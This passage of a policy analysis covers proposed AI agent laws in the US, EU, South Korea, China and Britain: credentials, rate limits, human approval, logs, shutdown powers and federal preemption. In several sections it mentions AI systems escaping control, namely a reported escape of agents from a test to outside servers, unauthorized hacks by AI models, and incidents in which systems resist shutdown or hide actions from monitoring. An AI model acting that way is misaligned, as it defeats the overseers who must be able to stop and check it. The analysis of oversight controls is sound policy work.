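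Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill also doesn't address agents that work through a user's own browser, like Perplexity's Comet, and is written for agents that use a separate access point. Since registration is a condition for using that access point, an agent that clicks through the ordinary website apparently wouldn't need to register, though it would seem to owe its user the same duties. A provider that found registration burdensome could have its agent use the website instead.

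### Credentials, identifiers and rate limits

Companies already apply several of the proposed controls to human employees. The most basic is a delegation credential, which gives an agent only part of a user's access, for a limited time. If she gives the agent her password instead, it can do everything she can. The draft before the U.S. Senate would give the standards agency NIST 180 days to identify or write standards for credentials that limit an agent's powers and that a user can revoke in real time.

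The platform would check the credential whenever the agent used it, and the FTC would regularly assess the platform. The most likely failure is that users grant agents too many permissions. If a user has to tick 30 boxes before an agent can reorder coffee, she will probably choose "allow everything". The draft would let the FTC set standard permissions for particular kinds of business, which could prevent some of this.

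An identifier lets a platform see that a request comes from software and which company is responsible for it. According to CyberScoop, providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. The June text is less specific. It requires the FTC to make requests verifiable and NIST to find ways to check an agent's identity and registration.

An identifier could let a platform block a misbehaving agent without closing its user's account. But a thief's software will bypass the access route meant for agents and pose as a human user, so identifiers mostly help platforms tell apart agents whose users follow the rules. Linking every agent to a named person would also give platforms another way to track people. A registered provider could reduce that problem by confirming that it has verified the user without sharing the user's name.

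Rate limits restrict how often an agent can act. Platforms could set reasonable thresholds and charge a fee or restrict use above them. A provider that considered the thresholds unfair could ask the FTC to review them. Warner's office has in mind agents that check a price thousands of times an hour. Such limits protect the platform's servers more than the user, because an agent can empty a user's bank account with a single request.

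Limits on how often an agent can take harmful actions would protect users and businesses better. Suppose an agent misunderstands an instruction and starts deleting one customer record a second. If an engineer notices after half an hour, 1,800 records will be gone. If the system allowed only one deletion every three minutes, 10 would be gone. As with spending limits, the company would have to count the actions of all its agents together.

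### Approval and logs

The AI AGENT Act relies on a user's instructions and reasonable expectations rather than requiring the user to approve individual purchases. For businesses, most guidance on approval is voluntary. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to give agents the fewest permissions their work requires and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". In practice, usually only the company would check whether its approvals were meaningful.

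A useful approval rule lists the actions that need approval, such as deletions, large payments and changes to security settings. It also requires that the reviewer see exactly what the agent will do. An agent's own summary, such as "tidy up old files", could describe the deletion of a year's invoices, so the harness can list the files instead. The reviewer must also be able to refuse, which is hard for a junior employee whose manager wants the job finished by five o'clock.

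The draft requires an agent to record its actions in real time and show the records to the user on request, which helps people find out afterwards what happened. The FTC and certification bodies could check that the agent does this. But the records cover only actions, so they might omit the hidden text that led to the runner's subscription.

A user could also tell an agent to delete its records. That protects her privacy, but a dishonest user could erase the proof of an order and then deny authorizing it. Requiring agents to keep payment records for at least a short period would mostly solve this. Companies that run agents in their own systems also need to store logs where the agents can't change them.

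### Shutdown

A user who revokes an agent's permission stops only that agent. The FTC would have 180 days to write rules for promptly notifying the platform of the revocation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to entire AI systems, which it defines to include software that uses AI to operate autonomously.

A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from producing output, cut off its users, or suspend a single account or pattern of use. The Department of Homeland Security would write the rules. After an emergency order, it would have to verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection or similar means. A company that failed to maintain these controls could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day.

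The ability to suspend a single account is important for agents. If the clinics' 300 agents started corrupting patient records, suspending the clinics' account would stop them, whereas shutting down the model behind them would also cut off every other business that uses it.

The bill makes an incident reportable if a system's unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage. An incident is also reportable, even if it causes no harm, when the system interferes with a shutdown instruction, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The last category, read literally, includes the runner's unwanted subscription. A company with millions of customers might have to report thousands of such mistakes, each within 15 days, which could make serious cases harder to notice.

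The bill's exclusion for tests might not cover an agent's escape from a test, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI's agents left the test when they reached Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could answer that the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define. Congress could settle this by specifying that the exclusion ends when a system affects computers outside the test.

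An order under the bill must be proportionate to the incident, but Homeland Security only has to consider a stepwise approach when it writes its rules. The possible steps include slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities and moving work to a backup. Lieu, the bill's sponsor, describes a stricter sequence, with restrictions first and a shutdown only as a last resort.

Backups matter because stopping an agent partway through a job can cause damage. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, neither database is complete. Stopping an agent reliably therefore requires a way to finish or undo the current step, and the company has to practice using it.

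### Controls that rise with authority

The AI AGENT Act would apply the same basic duties to an agent that reorders coffee and one that manages a pension, though the FTC could set special terms where money or safety is at stake. In business use, a company or regulator could go further by tying each control to what the agent is authorized to do.

Suppose a railway company uses an agent to maintain its ticket website. At first the agent only reads error reports. It later works on a test copy of the site, then proposes changes to the live site, and finally makes them itself. An invented set of controls for these four stages might look like this:

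| What the agent can do | Credential | Human approval | Log | Limits and shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read error reports | Read-only, with customers' names removed | None | Which reports it opened | Staff can cancel the credential |
| Edit a test copy | Works only on the copy, which has invented customers | A person reviews the finished work | Every command | A daily limit on computing |
| Propose changes to the live site | Works once, for one approved change | A named engineer approves each change | Also test results and the engineer's name | One change at a time |
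| Change the live site itself | Expires every hour and excludes payments | Only for deletions and security settings | Also automatic copies that the agent can't alter | Three changes an hour, automatic undo and regular shutdown drills |

The last stage needs the strongest technical controls because it has the fewest approvals. Suppose the agent misreads a discount at midnight and cuts every fare by $50 while the site is selling 40 tickets a minute. If an automatic check detects the drop in revenue and restores the old fares after two minutes, the company loses $4,000. If nobody notices for eight hours, it loses $960,000. At the third stage, an engineer might have caught the mistake before it took effect, but correct changes would also have had to wait until morning.

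The company also has to decide when to give the agent more authority. It might require 200 approved changes without a serious fault. An agent with a serious fault rate of 1.5 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing. If it then made 30 changes a day, it would cause a serious fault about every other day. A good record is therefore no reason to drop the automatic undo. The record also loses much of its value when the company replaces the model.

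None of the American bills described here would require these controls for the railway's agent. It isn't a custodial user agent, and the Kill Switch Act would impose duties only on a large company that supplies the model behind it.

### What has legal force

Singapore's voluntary guide, which looks at both an agent's reach and its supervision, is the closest official counterpart to the railway's scheme.

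The NIST standards in Warner's bill would also not be binding unless the FTC wrote them into its regulations. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that NIST might draw on existing work by bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force and the IEEE, an engineers' association. The Great American AI Act draft could give CAISI, which is part of NIST, a separate role through a voluntary testing program for models and virtual agents.

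| Initiative | Agents it concerns | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Agents that businesses develop or use | Voluntary guide |
| AI AGENT Act | Consumers' agents on large platforms | Senate bill; duties would bind if enacted |
| NIST standards under that act | The same agents | Would depend on the act; compulsory only through FTC rules |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Autonomous software that uses the most expensive AI systems | House bill; duties would bind if enacted |
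| Great American AI Act draft | Virtual agents, through federal tests | Discussion draft; tests would be voluntary |
| EU's draft Digital Fairness Act | Shopping agents | Commission proposal; would bind if adopted |

In August 2026, Rep. Ted Lieu argued that unauthorized hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass the "AI Kill Switch" bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

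### Auditing, tired reviewers and small firms

Goodman objects that the technology needed to govern agents as the draft specifies doesn't exist yet. There is no reliable record of an agent's reasoning, and when several agents interact, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to one of them. She doesn't consider this fatal, because government can advance auditing methods if it has the institutions to do so.

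Her objection applies more to the duty of loyalty than to record-keeping. The draft requires records of actions, which a harness can produce because every tool request passes through it. An auditor could test for disloyalty from outside, even though such a claim seems to require knowing why the agent chose one store over another. The auditor could give the agent 1,000 purchases in which the same product is cheaper at a store that pays no commission. If the agent chose the store that pays a commission 300 times, the FTC would have a strong case without any record of the agent's reasoning. A similar test would work less well for choices that depend on taste.

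Approval can also fail when people get more requests than they can read, as the shop owner did. Suppose the railway's agent takes 400 steps a day, of which 380 only read information, 15 edit the test copy and five change the live site. An engineer who spent a minute reviewing each step would need six hours and 40 minutes. If only the five live changes needed her approval, she could spend ten minutes on each and finish in 50 minutes.

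This is a good reply as long as the harness sorts the steps correctly. A small edit to a settings file may look harmless and still disable a security check. The company could also test its reviewers by occasionally planting a bad request. If they approved most of these, the company would know that their approvals offered little protection.

Registration could favor large firms, which have lawyers to complete the forms and deal with the FTC. A start-up also faces more risk from the draft's penalties. If its agent mishandled the data of 200,000 users, a fine of just $100 per user would come to $20 million. But Warner's office says the bill would let start-ups "compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies".

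The claim has some basis, because a start-up gains little from avoiding paperwork if Amazon can block the start-up's agent. The draft would give the start-up a right of access and open technical standards without license fees, and would let it register by self-declaration. Whether these benefits outweigh the burdens depends mostly on how quickly the FTC handles refusals. Congress could also exempt people who run an agent only for themselves, as the Kill Switch Act exempts systems for purely personal use.

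Goodman also thinks the registration system may require more independence than the FTC now has, because the Supreme Court upheld the President's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). An administration could, for example, delay registering a company whose owner had criticized it. Private certification bodies would reduce this risk only partly, because the FTC would decide which bodies to recognize.

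## How far each government's rules reach

Congress can preempt California's SB 53, or make it unenforceable, because the US Constitution ranks valid federal law above state law. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act contains a preemption provision, which *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes as the provision that draws the most opposition.

### A three-year override

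The draft would bar states from passing, keeping or enforcing any law that specifically regulates the development of an AI model. The ban would expire three years after enactment. States could still regulate models after deployment, including their distribution and use. General laws, such as those on privacy, civil rights and product liability, would also remain in force.

According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois by turning their main duties into national ones, which state attorneys general could help enforce. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish a summary of their training data, and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarks. But the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing and preempting,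 as Roll Call points out, and the state law would stop applying in either case.

The override would cover more companies than the federal duties that would replace state rules. In *The Great American AI Act* (2026), McGuireWoods expects those duties to affect relatively few companies, because they fall mainly on developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The override has no such revenue limit, so a start-up with $20 million in revenue would no longer have to describe its training data to Californians and would not have to file a federal report either. Trahan's office presents this as relief for start-ups and open-source developers.

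CAISI's authority would also end three years after enactment. If Congress did nothing, the federal system for licensing auditors would lose its supervisor just as the states regained their powers. California could then enforce SB 53 again, unless its legislature had repealed it, but companies would have spent three years building procedures for the federal system.

### Where development ends

SB 942 is a good test of the line between development and use. It requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems generate. A company can use ordinary software to add the mark to each finished picture before the user receives it, or train the model further so that every picture already carries the mark. The second method changes the model rather than the product, but both serve the same later use, which is to let people recognize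 a synthetic picture.

Read literally, the draft would not seem to override SB 942. Whether that law applies to a company depends on how many users it has, and a model normally has no public users before deployment. But Trahan's office lists the law's watermark rule as preempted, so the office reads "development" more broadly than the words suggest. A company challenging another state law could cite that reading in court, although judges give such documents limited weight. Overriding the watermark rule would also weaken the rest of SB 942. The law requires companies to offer a free tool for checking whether their systems made a picture, and the tool would have little to detect in a picture without a watermark.

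The Future of Privacy Forum expects laws that require changes to how developers train, test or design a model before release to face more difficulty. Suppose a state forbids companies to offer teenagers a chatbot that encourages self-harm. If a company can comply by filtering the chatbot's answers, the law regulates use. If filters miss too many conversations, the company has to retrain the model, so the law also affects development. The state would still have a good argument that it regulates only what companies offer. It would probably lose if it had instead ordered developers to remove certain material from their training data, even for the same purpose.

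States could use the draft's exception for laws on deployment to preserve their frontier laws. California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report by the day it releases a model. California could argue that this duty regulates the offering of a model, which the draft leaves to the states. It could even rewrite the rest of SB 53 as conditions for selling access to a model in California. The draft's sponsors clearly meant to replace SB 53, but the exception gives California a serious argument.

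### The dispute over a single rulebook

Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat who would support preemption. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos motivated her to back the bill. Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* lists the technology trade groups Business Software Alliance and Information Technology Industry Council among the draft's supporters.

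The industry mainly argues that companies can't follow 50 sets of state rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 were enacted. At a panel on 1 December, CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave the example of states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information the sites could use to do it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) also reports his warning that such inconsistencies cost small businesses most.

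The example doesn't support this draft, because age checks are a rule on use and the override would leave them in place. The three state frontier laws are mostly copied from one another, so they differ little on catastrophic risk. A company that reports imminent dangers to life within 24 hours and all other incidents within 72 hours meets the deadlines in all three states.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would replace the current minimum for state laws with a federal maximum. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the industry would use the clause to get state measures struck down in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. The uncertain status of the watermark law suggests that their concern is reasonable.

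Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill died this year, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, and states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division is fairly close to the draft's, although he plans to bring back his bill, which would require AI companies to publish safety protocols. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and override state laws only where they directly conflict with federal law.

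The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws without a new statute. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. It also cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" AI laws. In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration also asked Congress for sweeping preemption, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. EPIC responded that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

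An executive order can't repeal a state law, but pressure can lead a state to change its law before a court rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI Act in May, before a judge had decided the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. EPIC said the replacement dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

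### From a ceiling to a floor

The July version of the FRONTIER Act has a narrower override. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. AB 2013 would probably survive, because the training data summary it requires is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk. State whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because the override does not list them. The official summary mentions no expiry date.

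Read literally, the word "new" might spare state laws already in force, but the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The bill would also make its emergency power the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit does not apply to states, so the California shutdown power in Governor Newsom's recommendations might survive.

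On 19 November Trahan announced a switch to "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that describes the change the same way. According to early December reports, the SAFE AI Act draft and Schiff's MONITOR Act would also let states keep stronger laws. For the FRONTIER Act, the main evidence is a summary by Trahan, its sponsor, who had not released the full text by 29 November. The exact clauses matter in all three cases, because promising a floor doesn't settle how to compare a state law with the federal one.

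Suppose a developer of a frontier model has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $900 million on AI over three years. Illinois would require a yearly audit because of the developer's revenue, but the July FRONTIER Act would not, because the spending is below $1 billion. A federal law that set only minimum requirements would let Illinois keep its audit, but the clause in the July bill would override it.

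Incident-reporting rules are harder to compare. New York sets a 72-hour deadline but mostly covers only incidents that cause injury. If the final federal law allowed 15 days but also covered harmless escapes, New York's rule would have the stricter deadline and the narrower coverage. The state's deadline would survive for the incidents it covers if courts compared each duty separately, but it might not if they compared the laws as a whole. Congress could avoid years of litigation by telling courts to compare the laws duty by duty.

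| State rule | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act, July | FRONTIER Act, November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's safety frameworks | Overridden | Apparently overridden | Survives where more protective |
| Illinois's yearly audits | Overridden | Apparently overridden | Survives where more protective |
| California's whistleblower rules for frontier developers | Overridden, on the sponsors' reading | Probably survives | Probably survives |
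| California's training-data summaries | Overridden | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| A state rule on how employers use AI in hiring | Survives | Survives | Survives |

### Foreign developers under the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, selling access over the internet, offering a chatbot app and uploading the weights to a public repository can all count as placing a model on the market.

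A foreign provider must first appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps the model's documentation and deals with the AI Office. Open-source developers need one only if their model carries systemic risk. A model like DeepSeek's V3, with published weights and training compute below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, could therefore be used by millions of Europeans while its developer has no representative in the EU for the Commission to contact.

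The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint outside experts to do so. The developer may have to provide access to the source code and can be fined if it refuses. Before ordering a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, the Commission can negotiate and make the developer's promises legally binding. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, which postpones most of these questions for older models such as V3 and Llama 3.1.

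The effect of the maximum fine depends on whether the Commission can collect it. If an American laboratory with €18 billion in revenue and a subsidiary in Dublin refused an evaluation, the Commission could fine it up to €540 million, and the laboratory would have European assets and customers to lose. A Chinese start-up with €100 million in revenue could be fined up to €15 million for the same refusal, a much larger share of its revenue. But if it had no assets in Europe, the Commission would probably never receive the money, because courts rarely collect fines for foreign governments.

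The guidelines partly address this problem by making a company that the Commission can easily reach responsible for the model. If a foreign developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution, and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider. But that company may be unable to write the required summary of training data it has never seen, so it might have to choose another model.

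### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to assess and reduce risks throughout the life of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. They must also have a system for responding to safety incidents. The law applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users, and large foreign providers need a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The large laboratory from the earlier examples earns that much in roughly half a minute. The government has also promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

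China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public in mainland China, whatever the size of the model. China has no special category for models above a compute threshold. Services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment, and their providers must register their algorithms. The rules exempt development that does not lead to a service for the Chinese public, so they do little to restrict a laboratory that publishes weights for use abroad. The authorities can order technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them.

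### The British gaps

Britain has no statute on frontier AI. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights noted in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or block the release of dangerous ones. Testing by the AI Security Institute is voluntary, and a company does not have to act if the institute disagrees with its safety assessment.

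In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named ten gaps in Britain's rules. Britain lacks definitions of acceptable harm, statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and adequate controls on training, containment and internal use. It doesn't require safety evidence before release or reports of incidents, and nobody has the power to stop a model. It also has weak safeguards for irreversible releases, poor routes to compensation, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

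The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarizes its main recommendations. A new regulator, separate from the institute, could require independent checks of a company's safety claims, and developers of high-risk systems would have to give evaluators meaningful access. The regulator could pause dangerous training and tests, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Developers would have to report near misses as well as incidents, so a harmless escape like the one California's law doesn't cover would probably have to be reported.

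Ministers would decide how much risk is acceptable, using technical evidence from the institute. This division is sensible because the institute depends on companies' trust for much of its access, and companies might tell its staff less if they also decided on bans.

A British power to pause training would apply to fewer companies than a power to prohibit release. The committee notes that most of the companies that build the most advanced models are based in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. A British regulator could order Google DeepMind in London to pause training, but it could not stop an American company's training run in Texas. It could refuse to let the resulting model into Britain unless the company had met British standards during training. Whether that threat worked would depend on how much the company valued the British market, and some developers already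 release models late there or not at all.

The government normally has two months to answer a select committee, so its formal response is due by about 18 January 2027. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* also mentions an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill before Parliament, but this is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without government support.

### Models published abroad

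American rules can reach abroad easily when the developer is American. The suspension of Fable 5 in June also cut off customers in countries that had no say in the decision. TechCentral raises the same concern about Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body. Its tests would help determine which models reach African markets, but no African government would have a seat on its board.

The body would have much less power over Chinese developers. Hassabis wants its standard to apply to every frontier model, wherever it is developed, but does not explain how an American body would make companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu AI submit their models. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, disagrees with the premise of the proposal and argues that security comes from broad access. His company released its latest model as open source.

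Banning a closed Chinese model from the American market could work reasonably well. Congress would have to give the body's decisions legal force, and app stores, payment companies and cloud providers would have to refuse any model that had not passed. A developer that wanted American customers would then have a reason to submit its model. In 2024, the Commerce Department similarly barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States.

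The body could test published weights without the developer's help, but by then anyone could have copied them. Congress could require American hosting sites to remove a model that failed the tests and forbid cloud companies and other businesses to run it. Most companies would comply, which would greatly reduce accidents and careless use, but the rules would do little to stop a criminal with a copy and rented computers overseas.

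The July FRONTIER Act doesn't contain these duties. Its definition of a frontier developer covers any entity in interstate or foreign commerce, so a Chinese company with American customers could fall under it. The US government would find it as hard to collect a fine from that company as the European Commission would. The bill's emergency orders restrict only what a frontier developer does with a model. An American cloud company that hosted a dangerous Chinese model but hadn't trained a frontier model itself would apparently not have to obey such an order.

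Only China can stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model, so a standard that binds every developer before release would need China's agreement. The draft Great American AI Act, however, would have the US government form international coalitions on AI standards that exclude China unless the US Trade Representative certifies that it complies with World Trade Organization rules, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The British committee wants ministers to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to work toward common rules on testing, incident reports and high-risk releases, and to assess the options for a treaty. China belongs to the G20, so it would at least take part in the negotiations.
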